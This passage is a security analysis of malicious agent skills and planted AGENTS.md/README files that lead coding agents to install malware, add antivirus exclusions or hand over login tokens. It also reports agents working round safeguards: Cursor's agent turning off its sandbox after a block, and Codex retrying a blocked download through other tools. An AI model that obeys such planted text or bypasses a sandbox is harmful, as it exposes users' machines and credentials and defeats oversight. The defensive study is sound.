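Training a model to refuse to turn off antivirus software doesn't help much here either, because the request is to install a program. To refuse, the agent would have to judge whether the publisher is trustworthy, and the command contains almost no information about that. A user who has to approve the command has the same problem.

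The changes to AMSI and ETW also disappear when the process ends, so an administrator who checks the PC's security settings afterwards will find them all turned on.

A later campaign, TrojanPony, used a signed program in the same way but left Defender's settings changed. *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* (Zahn, November 2026) describes fake "improved" copies of popular skills for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Installing or using one started a renamed but genuine updater for the text editor Notepad++. The updater loaded a malicious library, which added exclusions to Defender and installed a trojan called MopsStealer.

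ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), a summary of research by the company AIR Security, adds that the library used a hidden PowerShell command to exclude the temporary folder and three others. The trojan then also altered AMSI. One of the fake skills started the updater every time it consulted its "council", so an agent could set off the malware by using the skill as intended.

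The table compares the three campaigns, supposing in each case that an agent followed the skill.

| Campaign | What the agent did | What weakened the protection | What defenders could find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Stealer skills on Macs | Ran an encoded command that fetched a script | A command in that script cleared the file's attributes | The command in the process log |
| DeepSeek-Claw | Installed a package from the internet | Code inside the GoToMeeting process changed its own memory | Altered components, while the process ran |
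| TrojanPony | Installed or used a skill | A command from the malicious library added Defender exclusions | The command in the process log and the new exclusions |

Defenders can look for the installation instead. Wani recommends monitoring for silent installations started by an unexpected program, and for changes to AMSI and ETW in memory, whatever started the process. An alert on the installation comes early enough to prevent the harm, but IT departments also install software silently, so defenders need to know which programs normally do this on a given PC. An alert on the memory changes would be much harder to attribute to legitimate activity, but by then the loader is already running.

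### GhostLoader and the false password prompt

The same instruction file also offered a manual installation for macOS, Linux and Windows, which led to GhostLoader. Zscaler covers GhostLoader only briefly because other companies had already analysed it. *GhostClaw Unmasked* (Palas, 2026) reported it in a fake OpenClaw installer on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. *GhostClaw expands beyond npm* (Xhaflaire, 2026) later reported it in a series of GitHub repositories, some posing as skills. All three reports list the same attacker-controlled server, so the samples very probably belong to one operation, though DeepSeek-Claw's copy may have differed in detail.

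In Xhaflaire's samples, the skill's instruction file looked harmless, but it relied on an installation script that began the attack. On a Mac, the script checked for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, and if it was missing, installed it in a folder that needed no administrator rights. The script turned off the certificate check for that download. Legitimate installers rarely do this, so defenders can treat it as a warning sign.

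The script then ran disguised JavaScript that cleared the terminal, displayed fake progress bars and requested the user's password. Palas found a version claiming that OpenClaw needed administrator privileges to store credentials in the keychain. Wani describes fake prompts on macOS and Linux that imitate the one from sudo, the standard command for running something with administrator rights.

As in the Atomic Stealer campaign, the malware itself displayed the password prompts. It checked each password with a genuine system tool, which on a Mac displays no dialog of its own, so the attackers knew when a password was correct. In Palas's sample, the user had up to five attempts and saw a realistic error message after each wrong one. On a Mac, the malware used the correct password to unlock passwords saved in Chrome and similar browsers.

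GhostLoader also tried to get the user to weaken a protection by hand. If it couldn't read certain protected folders, it showed a dialog explaining how to give Terminal Full Disk Access, a macOS permission that covers data such as messages and mail. It opened the real settings page. Like the Finder permission in the earlier campaign, this one could carry over to other programs, including an agent the user later started from Terminal.

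Unlike the Atomic Stealer variant in the earlier campaign, GhostLoader took the configuration and credentials of OpenClaw and two similar agents. It also took SSH keys, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. It then copied itself to a hidden folder that looked like part of npm and added lines to the shell's startup files to relaunch itself. Palas recommends replacing every exposed credential and, if possible, reinstalling the operating system.

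The password prompt suggests that the attackers designed this path mainly for people. A person has to answer a prompt in a terminal, and an agent normally doesn't know its user's password. The agent might pass the request to the user, and some versions could display a dialog instead, but neither Palas nor Xhaflaire reports a test with an agent. The Windows path suited an unattended agent better because its installation ran silently.

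### What is known about victims

None of these reports identifies a victim of DeepSeek-Claw or estimates how many there were. Wani mostly writes that either an AI agent or a user runs the command, but the report's summary says the attack manipulates agents into running the installer silently. The report includes no test with OpenClaw and no log from an infected PC, and its account of the attack begins with a developer downloading the skill. Zscaler's evidence shows that an agent following the instructions would have infected the PC, but not that any agent did so.

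Later coverage doesn't fill this gap. CyCraft and *Malicious OpenClaw skill spreads Remcos RAT & GhostLoader* (Salivio, 2026) both rely on Zscaler's report and add no new cases. The security company ThreatDown analysed a separate OpenClaw skill that delivered an infostealer to Windows, and said its only purpose was to trick the user into downloading and running a program.

The available numbers measure interest in the malicious files, not infections. One repository that appears in both Jamf's and Zscaler's reports had 386 stars, which are similar to likes. ThaiCERT's *Malicious npm Package “OpenClaw” Distributes GhostLoader Malware to Steal Sensitive Data* (2026) reported more than 180 downloads of the fake npm installer in its first week, but the installer is a separate route from the skill, and automated scanners also download packages. Infobae's *Alertan sobre plugins falsos de Claude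 Code que esconden troyanos* (2026) notes that the figure of 487 for TrojanPony counts repositories, not infected computers or people.

Xhaflaire offers a more indirect clue, a noticeable rise in downloads of an old, unrelated npm package called "antigravity" that some versions of GhostLoader's installer tried to install. But the attempt could fail because the requested version didn't exist, and a failed attempt probably wouldn't count as a download. Some of the rise could also have come from people looking for Google's coding tool, which is also called Antigravity.

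A process log from an infected PC could show whether an agent ran the Windows command, but none of the published accounts includes one. The loader couldn't have kept the relevant entries out of the log, because PowerShell and Windows Installer started before it disabled anything.

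## Instructions planted in code repositories and download folders

Coding agents read files in the folder where they work, so an attacker can reach them without a skill marketplace. That folder may be a code repository (where developers keep a project's files) that the user has just copied from a stranger, or the folder where the browser saves downloads. Anyone who can put a text file there can attempt a prompt injection.

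A README introduces a software project to human readers, often with setup steps. An instruction file gives directions to agents, such as how to build and test the project. It is usually named AGENTS.md, an open convention that several agents follow, including OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Anthropic's Claude Code looks for CLAUDE.md. According to *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025), agents add the content of instruction files to their prompts automatically. An agent therefore normally has these instructions from the start, though it may never open the README.

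Three reports from 2026 describe attacks through files containing planted instructions. In June, Hall and Engelbrecht demonstrated one for 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI, in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*. In July, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf described another in AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief*. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, dated 22 October, describes a third, involving a file on a customer's computer.

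| Report | Who planted the text | Why the agent read it | What the agent did | Laboratory or real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall and Engelbrecht | The researchers | Its user asked it to set up a project | Ran a setup step that fetched and ran a hostile command | Laboratory |
| AI Now Institute | The researchers | Its user asked for a security review | Ran a hidden program | Laboratory |
| Forever Security, customer's computer | Unknown | It started in the Downloads folder | Tried to install a malicious package | Real use, blocked |
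| Forever Security, own tests | The researchers | It started in the Downloads folder | Installed the package (Codex) or exposed a login token (Claude Code) | Laboratory |

### Ordinary tasks that lead to hostile code

In the 0DIN demonstration, a developer asked Claude Code to get a newly copied project running. Claude Code read the setup notes and installed the listed dependencies. When it tried to use the software, it got an error message saying that the project needed one more initialisation step, which it ran, as most programmers would. This step started a script that looked up a text record in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses, and ran the record's contents as a command. The command opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can type commands on someone else's computer. The attacker then had the same access rights as the developer,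 whose terminal displayed two routine status messages.

The hostile command was in a DNS record rather than the repository, so an attacker could replace it by editing the record. The staging page for the skills that installed Atomic Stealer could also change after publication. A reviewer couldn't have seen the command, but could have seen that the script ran whatever a DNS lookup returned, which is unusual for a setup script. Claude Code could have read the script too. Hall and Engelbrecht therefore go too far in concluding that no scanner or human reviewer would catch the attack. They also recommend that agents show users the contents of any script a setup command starts, along with anything the script fetches. A process log should also contain good evidence of the attack: a setup script that descends from the agent, a DNS lookup, and then an interactive shell with an outgoing connection.

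AI Now's attack began with a request to check code for security problems. Milanov and Khlaaf took a copy of geopy, an open-source library for looking up map coordinates, and added a few files. The README recommended a security-checking script. The script mentioned well-known code-checking tools but also started a hidden program. A decoy file made that program look like the compiled form of harmless source code. The agents examined the script and the program, judged both safe and ran them as part of the review.

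The tests covered Claude Code with three models (Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8) and Codex with GPT-5.5. Both agents ran in modes where an AI classifier approves commands it classifies as safe and the user sees only the rest. The Hacker News' *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked* (2026) notes that users must turn these modes on. With stricter settings, a person could have refused the script. The AI Now Institute doubts that this would help much, because people who approve many requests stop reading them carefully.

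In some runs, Sonnet 5 recognised that the added files didn't belong to the official version of geopy, and in others, Opus 4.8 recognised that the program didn't match its supposed source code. Both ran the program anyway. When Milanov and Khlaaf asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the code contained prompt injections, neither found any.

These results complicate the earlier finding that Gemini 3 Flash could spot a malicious step when reviewing a skill for VirusTotal. VirusTotal used the model to read and summarise, so a mistake would have produced only a bad summary. AI Now's agents could run the code they were reviewing, so a mistake gave the attacker control of a process on the computer.

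Milanov and Khlaaf argue that developers can't fix this weakness in the models. Their attack, written for Sonnet 4.6, worked unchanged on the other three models, which is good evidence that it doesn't depend on a quirk of one model. It is weaker evidence that better models won't help, because they report numerous successful repetitions but no success rate, and the models in the SkillHarm benchmark differed widely in how often they installed malware. A better model may well fail less often, although no published test has found one that never fails.

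Hall and Engelbrecht don't give a success rate either, but other researchers have measured similar attacks. eWEEK's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) cites a study of 314 injected instructions in which the coding tools GitHub Copilot and Cursor ran malicious commands in up to 84% of cases. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* describes tests in which these instructions led agents to send out sensitive data in up to 85% of cases. Both figures are maximums, so typical rates were lower.

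The Hacker News knew of no real attack that had used AI Now's method. But people outside laboratories have planted instructions and hostile files in projects. The maintainer of jqwik, a testing tool, added text telling agents to delete the project's tests and code. Claude Code detected this instruction and stopped, but some other agents didn't. Google Cloud describes a malicious settings file in a supposed coding challenge, and its analysts linked the attack to a threat actor they track. A code editor processes that file when the user opens the folder, so the attack didn't depend on a model following instructions.

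Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to plant instructions and only has to register a package or domain name that a company's own documentation already points to. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, describes research on documentation that large companies and defence contractors publish on their websites for AI systems to read. Of 8,265 such files, 120 pointed to software packages or domain names that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of the names and supplied packages that would contact their server. The first response arrived within an hour.

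### The file in the Downloads folder

Forever Security's software for monitoring AI agents blocked a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing function-color, a known malicious npm package. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026), the block was routine, but the instruction to install the package came from an unusual source, an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, where the agent had started its session. The file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines and was aimed at Codex.

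Nobody knows who wrote the file or how it got there. Forever Security suspects a website, because a web page can start a download without a click. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* adds that Chrome, Edge and Firefox save downloads in this folder without asking where to put them. It also reports that the news site BleepingComputer confirmed the method with a harmless file. A website could therefore have delivered the file, but the user or another program could also have saved it.

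The researchers then tried the customer's file on Codex in an isolated virtual machine. In more than 90% of attempts, whatever the task, Codex first added a server to its own settings and then installed the package. Most attempts used a harmless substitute that only opened a calculator. The changed settings applied to every later Codex session on the computer, so deleting AGENTS.md wouldn't have ended the infection. The unfamiliar server in the settings file also gives defenders lasting evidence.

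Claude Code was harder to fool. The researchers wrote their own CLAUDE.md, which presented a settings change as part of a company's internal network. In about half of the tests, Claude Code made the change and began sending its model requests through a server that the researchers controlled. The requests included the user's login token, which the researchers used to get into the account as its owner. Their server could also pose as the model in the next session and send the agent commands to run outside its sandbox. In about a fifth of the tests, they got code to run within the same session. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* also attributes token theft to the customer's file, but Help Net Security's more detailed account attributes it only to the researchers' file.

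About half of Forever's customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder at least sometimes, and Clubic reports that more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions started there. Cornelißen (2026) cautions in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* that nobody has independently checked the company's figures and that its report also serves as advertising. The evidence of planted instructions in real use is one file on one computer. David (2026) notes in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that Forever says it stopped the agent in that case before any code ran.

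### Warnings that depend on a person opening a file

A browser that saves AGENTS.md probably labels it as a download, with the quarantine attribute on a Mac or the Mark of the Web on Windows. Gatekeeper and SmartScreen use these labels when someone opens a program, but a coding agent only reads the file as text, so the label has no effect even if nobody removes it.

The agent then fetches the software itself. A package manager probably leaves its downloads unlabelled, as other command-line downloaders usually do. An npm package typically runs inside Node.js, which the user has already installed, so the operating system detects a familiar program starting. Because nobody double-clicks a downloaded app, the warning designed for that moment doesn't appear. Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) reports that Forever blames this mismatch between defences that assume a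 person acts and agents that read and carry out instructions by themselves, rather than a bug in any one product.

The 0DIN attack gave file scanners even less to examine, because the hostile command existed only as a DNS record until the script ran it. AI Now tested its attack on Linux, which has neither Gatekeeper nor SmartScreen, so its results don't directly measure those protections. On a Mac, a repository copied from the command line would probably be unlabelled too, and XProtect probably wouldn't recognise a program written for a single attack.

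Coding tools have their own warning, which asks whether the user trusts a folder. AI Now Institute says its attack didn't require the user to trust the folder, because the instructions were in a README, not a settings file. Codex follows AGENTS.md only in trusted folders, but Help Net Security reports that Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. This is a poor fit for Downloads because the user's decision continues to apply as its contents change.

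Only the package check worked on the customer's computer, and it relied on matching a known malicious name. The campaign behind function-color had gone unnoticed for about two years, and during that time the same check would probably have let the package through.

### Whether this is a flaw in the product

Forever's researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, write that "there is nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch". They think an agent that obeys the instruction file in its folder is working as designed, like a browser that displays a phishing page. They therefore advise users to keep agents out of the Downloads folder, read unfamiliar instruction files first and check the agent's settings for servers they didn't add. They also advise anyone who finds a planted file to replace their login token. Milanov and Khlaaf agree that a patch won't solve the problem, but they go further and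 advise against letting any agent read untrusted data if it can run arbitrary code.

Prompt Security's *When Your Repo Starts Talking* criticizes the AGENTS.md convention for having no security model and setting no boundary between documentation and privileged instructions. In its mode for unattended work, Codex follows AGENTS.md without asking for approval, which Backslash Security classifies as a critical vulnerability.

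The comparison with a browser also supports Forever's conclusion less than it seems to. Browsers warn users about known phishing sites, even though displaying those pages isn't a bug. Developers could likewise make agents ignore instruction files in the Downloads folder, or always require approval before an agent changes its own settings. Either change would interfere with the attack that Forever found, though it wouldn't make a model better at recognising attacks.

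Most of what is known about the developers' position comes from their replies to related reports. Clubic credits OpenAI and Anthropic with the advice about the Downloads folder, but Help Net Security and Mynavi News attribute it to Forever. Neither of those two outlets includes a reply from OpenAI or Anthropic. AI Now told both companies about its attack, although the attack fell outside their security disclosure policies.

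OpenAI did give its reasons in an earlier case. In July 2025, a security team at the chip maker NVIDIA reported that a malicious software dependency could redirect Codex by writing an AGENTS.md file. According to NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, OpenAI concluded that this added no significant risk beyond that of the compromised dependency, and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls the assessment fair, because a malicious dependency can already run code. That reasoning doesn't apply to the Downloads folder, because a website that saves a text file there can't run anything on the computer unless an agent follows the text.

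Anthropic and Microsoft have relied on the folder warning. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code* (2026) covers another set of Forever's findings, in which a file opened in a coding tool's built-in browser could read the rest of the disk. Both companies declined Forever's reports because the user had already chosen to trust the project. Weizman replied that an agent is unusable without that trust, so "everyone just hits 'Trust'". Anthropic did accept a report that Noma Security filed a day after Forever's. By 29 October, three months after receiving Forever's report, OpenAI hadn't answered, and neither Codex nor Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, had a fix.

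Developers have more readily fixed flaws that let a project file take effect without the user's approval. The security company Check Point found that a hidden setting in a project could run a command as soon as Claude Code opened the project, and that another file could start an outside server without a warning. ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla* reports that these flaws have been fixed, but that Check Point considers agents' automatic trust in project files the larger problem. The AI Now Institute counted three such patches from Anthropic in six months, none of which affected an attack through a README.

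Cursor fixed a related flaw on 1 October, three weeks after Forever reported it. A web page hid a command for the agent behind a harmless-looking button, and the user approved the command with one keypress. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. The attack didn't always succeed.

Since September 2026, Claude Code has read AGENTS.md when a folder contains no CLAUDE.md, according to Cornelißen. A file that an attacker plants for Codex can therefore reach Claude Code too, though Claude Code may refuse to follow its instructions.

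## Legitimate software that asks for the same exceptions

Most of the steps in these attacks also occur in ordinary installations. Developers of legitimate software have asked users to remove the quarantine attribute, exclude folders from antivirus scans and turn off a Linux security system, usually for a technical reason. An agent or monitoring tool that treats any one of these steps as proof of an attack will often be wrong.

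The main example on Macs is Homebrew, a free package manager that many developers use to install software from the command line. It installs prebuilt applications from recipes called casks. Unlike most command-line downloaders, Homebrew attaches the quarantine attribute to these applications so that Gatekeeper checks them. For years it offered an option to leave the attribute off. People commonly used this option to avoid the warning about unidentified developers, according to Nash's *What Homebrew 5.0.0 means for your Mac fleet*, written for a company that sells Homebrew management tools.

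### Why Homebrew withdrew the option

On 12 November 2025, Homebrew's *5.0.0* (2025) deprecated the option and announced that in September 2026 the project would disable all casks in its official collection that failed Gatekeeper's checks. The project explained that it "does not wish to easily provide circumvention to macOS security features".

The maintainers gave more detail on GitHub, and a user reposted their explanation in a forum thread titled *Shame on you, Homebrew, for effectively killing FOSS apps from casks* (FOSS is free and open-source software). The maintainers pointed out that Apple had made Gatekeeper harder to override the year before, that macOS 26 is the last version for Intel Macs, and that Macs with Apple chips won't run native code without a valid signature.

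The change to Gatekeeper came with macOS 15. *Sequoia Removes Gatekeeper Contextual Menu Override* (Tsai, 2024) quotes the journalist Jason Snell, who found that he could no longer Control-click an app that lacked notarization to open it. He had to go to Settings, confirm his choice again and enter his password. Homebrew's option skipped all of these steps, so it now saved users much more effort than before.

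Apple's chips don't run completely unsigned native apps, but a free ad hoc signature meets that requirement, and macOS requires nothing more when the quarantine attribute is absent. The hardware requirement therefore supports only part of Homebrew's policy, because Homebrew also chose to require notarization.

### What happened in September 2026

The disabling very probably went ahead on schedule. Homebrew's *6.0.0* (2026) still described it as on track in June 2026, and it needed no further decision. Homebrew's *Deprecating, Disabling and Removing* allows maintainers to put a future date in a cask's recipe. Installation proceeds with a warning until that date and fails with an error from then on.

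WineHQ's bug report *Homebrew packages deprecated; will be disabled Q3 2026* shows how this affected Wine, a well-known free project that runs Windows programs on other operating systems. Wine's three Homebrew casks carried a notice that they didn't pass the Gatekeeper check and would be disabled on 1 September 2026. Unless somebody fixed the packages or changed the date, new installations of Wine through Homebrew stopped working that day.

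By late November, Homebrew's *FAQ* had an entry on why a cask might have been disabled or removed after a macOS security check. Homebrew's *Acceptable Casks* page now also excludes apps that need Gatekeeper turned off or bypassed. Neither page gives the number of casks affected. Homebrew automatically removes disabled casks from the official collection after a year, so those disabled on 1 September 2026 should disappear in September 2027.

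The date when the option itself stopped working is less clear. Homebrew usually makes a deprecated option return an error in the next minor or major release and deletes it in the one after. On that schedule, this option would return an error from version 5.1.0, in March 2026, and be deleted in 6.0.0, in June, but these dates are not confirmed.

The September deadline applied only to the official collection. Anyone can publish casks in a third-party repository, which Homebrew calls a tap. Since version 6.0.0, users have had to explicitly trust a third-party tap before installing from it. Help Net Security's *Homebrew 7.0.0 is out, here's what changed for security* (2026) describes this requirement as still the main protection against a malicious third-party cask. Homebrew also runs installation steps in a sandbox, but the installed application runs with the user's rights, and the project warns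 that sandboxing "cannot make untrusted software safe to run".

An agent could presumably trust a tap by running one more command, unless its harness asked the user first. According to *7.0.0* (McQuaid, 2026), third-party taps can also use an older kind of installation hook, which runs the publisher's own code, until 11 December 2027. The official taps already reject these hooks.

### The objections from free software developers

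To get an app notarized, a developer needs a membership of Apple's developer programme, which costs $99 a year. Apple waives the fee for some non-profit organisations, but a volunteer who publishes a free app alone normally has to pay it. Critics of Homebrew's decision object that it means developers need an Apple subscription to distribute free software through the most convenient channel on the Mac.

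They also have a security argument. Homebrew agrees that failing the check "is not a malware verdict", and people still want an app after its cask is removed. The protections listed in Homebrew's security guide include human review of all changes and checking downloads against a recorded checksum. A user who now gets the same unsigned app from a website loses both. But a reviewed cask doesn't identify the developer to Apple or give Apple a ticket to revoke. It also can't establish that the app is harmless, and Homebrew doesn't claim that it does.

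Paying the fee doesn't solve every problem either. Tsai, who sells Mac software, reported in 2024 that a significant number of his customers still got a false message that his notarized apps were damaged. Control-clicking had never helped with this error. Forum users often suggest removing the quarantine attribute instead, so even developers who follow Apple's rules may have customers who look for the command to do so.

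Homebrew's change may make some legitimate installs of unsigned apps look more like malware to defenders. With the old option, Homebrew never attached the quarantine attribute, and the process log showed an ordinary Homebrew command with an extra setting. People who still want an unsigned app may now download it and remove the attribute with a separate command, perhaps after every update. The malicious script in the OpenClaw campaign did much the same. Removals should still become rarer among people who use only official casks.

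### Other permissions that Homebrew needs

Some Homebrew casks contain the vendor's installer package, which runs outside Homebrew's sandbox and can ask for administrator rights. A password request during software installation is therefore normal, which helps explain why the fake password prompts from Atomic Stealer and GhostLoader could be convincing.

GhostLoader also got users to give Terminal Full Disk Access, which Homebrew users can have a legitimate reason to grant too. Since macOS 13, Homebrew can update an application in place only if the terminal has either this permission or a narrower one called App Management. Otherwise Homebrew removes the old version and installs the new one, and the app loses its Dock position and the permissions the user had given it. App Management is safer because it leaves the user's messages and mail protected, but Homebrew's FAQ presents the two permissions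 as equally suitable for this purpose.

Some unusual requests are still useful warning signs. GhostLoader's installation script turned off the certificate check for a download, and Homebrew rejects any installer package that requires this. A monitoring rule that flags disabled certificate checks should produce fewer false alarms from Homebrew's official casks than one that flags password prompts.

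### Antivirus exclusions and SELinux

Microsoft itself sometimes asks for antivirus exclusions on Windows servers. Its guidance for Exchange Server, the company's email server, has long listed folders and processes for administrators to exclude from scanning. A scanner can lock a database or log file when Exchange needs to write to it, which can damage the database or stop the server.

In February 2023, Microsoft's Exchange team told administrators to remove some of these exclusions, which covered two folders and two processes, including PowerShell. The team warned that keeping them might prevent antivirus software from detecting web shells, which are scripts that let an attacker control a server through its website. An administrator who had followed the earlier advice would have had a PowerShell exclusion that looked like an attacker's work. The breadth of an exclusion still helps an investigator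 somewhat. TrojanPony excluded the temporary folder, where almost any program can put files, while a database vendor usually names the folder that holds its own data.

A similar case on Linux involves SELinux, a part of the kernel that limits what each program can do, even when the user's account permissions would allow more. Red Hat's distributions turn it on by default. For years, the official installation guide for Kubernetes, which runs software in containers, has told administrators of these machines to put SELinux in permissive mode, where it records violations but doesn't block them. According to the guide, this effectively disables SELinux and is needed so that containers can access the host's files. The instructions also change a configuration file, so the setting survives a restart and an auditor can find it later.

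Both changes need administrator rights, which an agent on a server often has already, because administrators commonly use it to install system software.

### Why an agent may treat these steps as normal

Coding agents and Homebrew are often on the same machines. Homebrew's *Cask Install Events (365 days)* ranks Codex and Claude Code as the two most frequently installed casks in the year to 14 November 2026, with about 1.3 million and 1.2 million events. These figures include upgrades and reinstallations, so they don't measure how many people use either agent, but they do indicate that Homebrew is a common way to install one. An agent on a Mac with Homebrew will probably also use it to install missing tools.

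Language models learn from public text, including installation guides, README files and forum answers. Nash thinks that developers of unsigned casks may have put the no-quarantine option in their instructions, and that users may have followed them without understanding the risk. A model trained on such pages would have been given many examples of removing a protection between downloading an app and opening it, usually with no sign that anything went wrong afterwards. The model may therefore treat the same step as normal when it appears in a malicious skill.

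This explanation is an inference from how developers train models, not an experimental result. To test it, researchers could give agents the same removal step for well-known software whose real documentation includes it and for comparable software whose documentation doesn't. If familiarity matters, agents should question the step more often when the documentation doesn't include it.

Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because agents in the Skill-Inject tests sometimes followed plainly harmful instructions that no legitimate installation guide contains.

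A model trained mostly on text from before Homebrew's change in November 2025 may also still suggest the deprecated option. If Homebrew returns an error, the agent may look for another way to finish the installation, and removing the attribute directly is an obvious one. Cursor's agent did something similar when it turned off its sandbox after the sandbox blocked a command. An agent that removed the attribute this way would be disabling a protection without any attacker involved.

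### How often an alert would be right

A security team that wants to detect these attacks has to consider how many legitimate sessions contain the same action. As a hypothetical example, suppose that agents on a company's Macs carry out 10,000 setup sessions, 10 of which are malicious. Nine of the malicious sessions remove the quarantine attribute, and so do 5% of the 9,990 legitimate ones.

An alert on the removal alone would catch 9 attacks, but it would also go off in about 500 legitimate sessions. The share of alerts that are right is:

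9 ÷ (9 + 499.5) ≈ 1.8%

The alert catches 90% of the attacks, but about 98% of the sessions it flags are legitimate, because legitimate sessions are so much more common. At ten minutes per alert, the team would spend about 85 hours finding nine attacks. Analysts with that workload are likely to start closing alerts without reading them.

Now suppose the team alerts only on a combination of signs, such as an agent's command downloading a program from an unfamiliar server, removing its quarantine attribute and running it from a temporary folder. If this combination appears in 8 malicious sessions and in 0.1% of legitimate ones, there are about 10 false alarms:

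8 ÷ (8 + 9.99) ≈ 44%

The team misses one more attack than before but has only 18 alerts to examine, which takes about three hours. The result also depends heavily on how common attacks are. The table changes only the number of malicious sessions.

| Malicious sessions in 10,000 | Alerts on removal alone that are right | Alerts on the combination that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 7% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 44% |
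| 100 | 15% | 89% |

A company can also improve the simple alert by reducing legitimate removals. If it allowed only notarized software, and the share of legitimate sessions with a removal fell from 5% to 1%, the alert would be right about 8% of the time. For half of the alerts to be right, the share would have to fall to about 0.09%.

The most fragile assumption is that the combination appears in 0.1% of legitimate sessions. Multiplying the rates of the separate signs would give that figure if 5% of legitimate sessions remove the attribute, 10% download an application from an unfamiliar server and 20% run something from a temporary folder. This calculation is correct only if the signs are independent, and somebody installing an unsigned free app may well do all three. If half of the sessions with a removal also included such a download, and a fifth of those ran the program from a temporary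 folder, the combination would appear in 0.5% of legitimate sessions, and the alert would be right only about 14% of the time. A security team therefore has to count how often the whole combination occurs in its own records.

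## What endpoint sensors record when ordinary coding agents work

To count how often a suspicious combination occurs in legitimate sessions, a security team needs records of what agents do on its computers. Endpoint protection already collects many of these records. The security companies Sophos and Elastic have described what their products recorded in the summer of 2026. Sophos analysed a week of rule hits from its customers' Windows PCs, and Elastic reconstructed several days of activity on one Mac.

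### A week of rule hits on Windows

Sophos's product contains a behavioural engine, which monitors what programs do instead of comparing files with known malware. Some of its rules block an action, while silent rules only record it. Sophos's *When AI agents look like attackers* counts the machines on which a coding agent, or a program the agent started directly or indirectly, triggered these rules during seven days in June 2026.

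Sophos sorted the hits mostly by ATT&CK category. Credential access, which covers attempts to get at stored passwords, cookies and keys, made up 56.2% of hits on blocking rules. Execution, which covers ways of running code that attackers favour, made up 28.8%. Of the hits on silent rules, 38.5% were for evasion and 34.0% were for command and control, which covers communication between malware and its operator. Sophos attributes the silent hits to agents making network requests, starting other programs and writing commands in patterns that attackers also use.

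The rule that accounted for the most credential hits (42.6%) blocks programs that use Windows' own encryption service to decrypt credentials saved in a browser. One source of these hits was GStack, a widely used collection of skills for coding agents. Its browsing skill decrypts saved browser data so that an agent can operate a browser. Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless, but still thinks the rule was right to trigger because it exists to stop this action.

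Other cases were harder to judge. Claude Code, whose user had turned off its approval prompts, closed a running browser and started a Python script that read the browser's stored credentials. It also listed the entries in Windows' password store. On another PC, Cursor tried to put a script in the folder of programs that Windows starts at login. Sophos blocked the script but never saw its contents, so it couldn't tell what the script was for.

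A further 4.1% of the blocking hits came from a protection that stops programs with a low reputation in Sophos's data. None of the programs it stopped appeared malicious. A developer's newly compiled program would probably have a low reputation, as would a new infostealer.

### What the percentages measure

Each percentage is one category's share of the hits in its own chart. Sophos doesn't report how many PCs ran an agent or how many commands the agents issued, so readers can't calculate what share of those PCs triggered an alert or what share of the commands looked suspicious. The figures therefore can't supply the false-alarm rate that a base-rate calculation needs. They also depend on which rules Sophos has written. Credential access leads the blocking chart partly because Sophos chose to block it instead of just recording it.

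Counting machines instead of events prevents one persistent agent from dominating the results, but a machine that triggered rules in two categories presumably counts in both.

Sophos doesn't publish the number of machines either, but the blocking figures may well describe fewer than a hundred PCs. The smallest total that produces 56.2%, 28.8% and 4.1% after rounding is 73, made up of 41, 21 and 3 machines and a remainder of 8. Sophos also divides the credential hits among four rules, and the smallest total that fits those shares is 47. That is slightly more than 41, as it would be if a few machines had triggered more than one credential rule. Multiples of these totals and some other larger numbers also fit, but if the real totals were in the thousands, it would be quite a coincidence for such small numbers to fit both charts. Sophos itself calls the analysis a first pass.

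The charts also don't show how often agents weakened a protection. Sophos would probably count this as evasion, but it doesn't break that category down.

*When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) comes closer to giving a false-alarm rate. Fishbein's company, Intezer, sells software that sorts security alerts. Of about 16.9 million alerts it reviewed, about 73,000 involved AI tools. Intezer classed 94.1% of these as legitimate activity and 5.8% as real risks without an attacker, such as an agent running with its approval prompts off. About 15 alerts (0.02%) were attacks. The examples are mainly phishing emails that used the names of AI companies, and Fishbein writes that no organisation's own agent had carried out a confirmed attack.

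That result is reassuring, but it depends on recognising a hijacked agent. An agent that installed a fake prerequisite might appear to be doing ordinary setup, and automated triage closed 81.7% of the AI-related alerts without showing them to an analyst. Fishbein also found that a detection for disabling security tools had triggered on ordinary Codex sessions, so such an alert isn't proof that an agent turned anything off.

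Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* reviewed 86 cases that the company's analysts had tagged for AI involvement in the year to 29 June 2026, and confirmed 34 as hostile. These include cases in which attackers used AI for their own work, so they don't show how many agents turned against their users.

### An agent that changed tools when blocked

In one example from Sophos's data, an agent behaved like an intruder while doing something harmless. Codex needed Python and tried to download the installer from Python's official site, using a Windows certificate-management tool that can also fetch files. Sophos blocked this, and a second later Codex tried again with a different destination for the file. Ten minutes after that, it tried several more variations and then switched to a Windows file-transfer tool, which another rule blocked.

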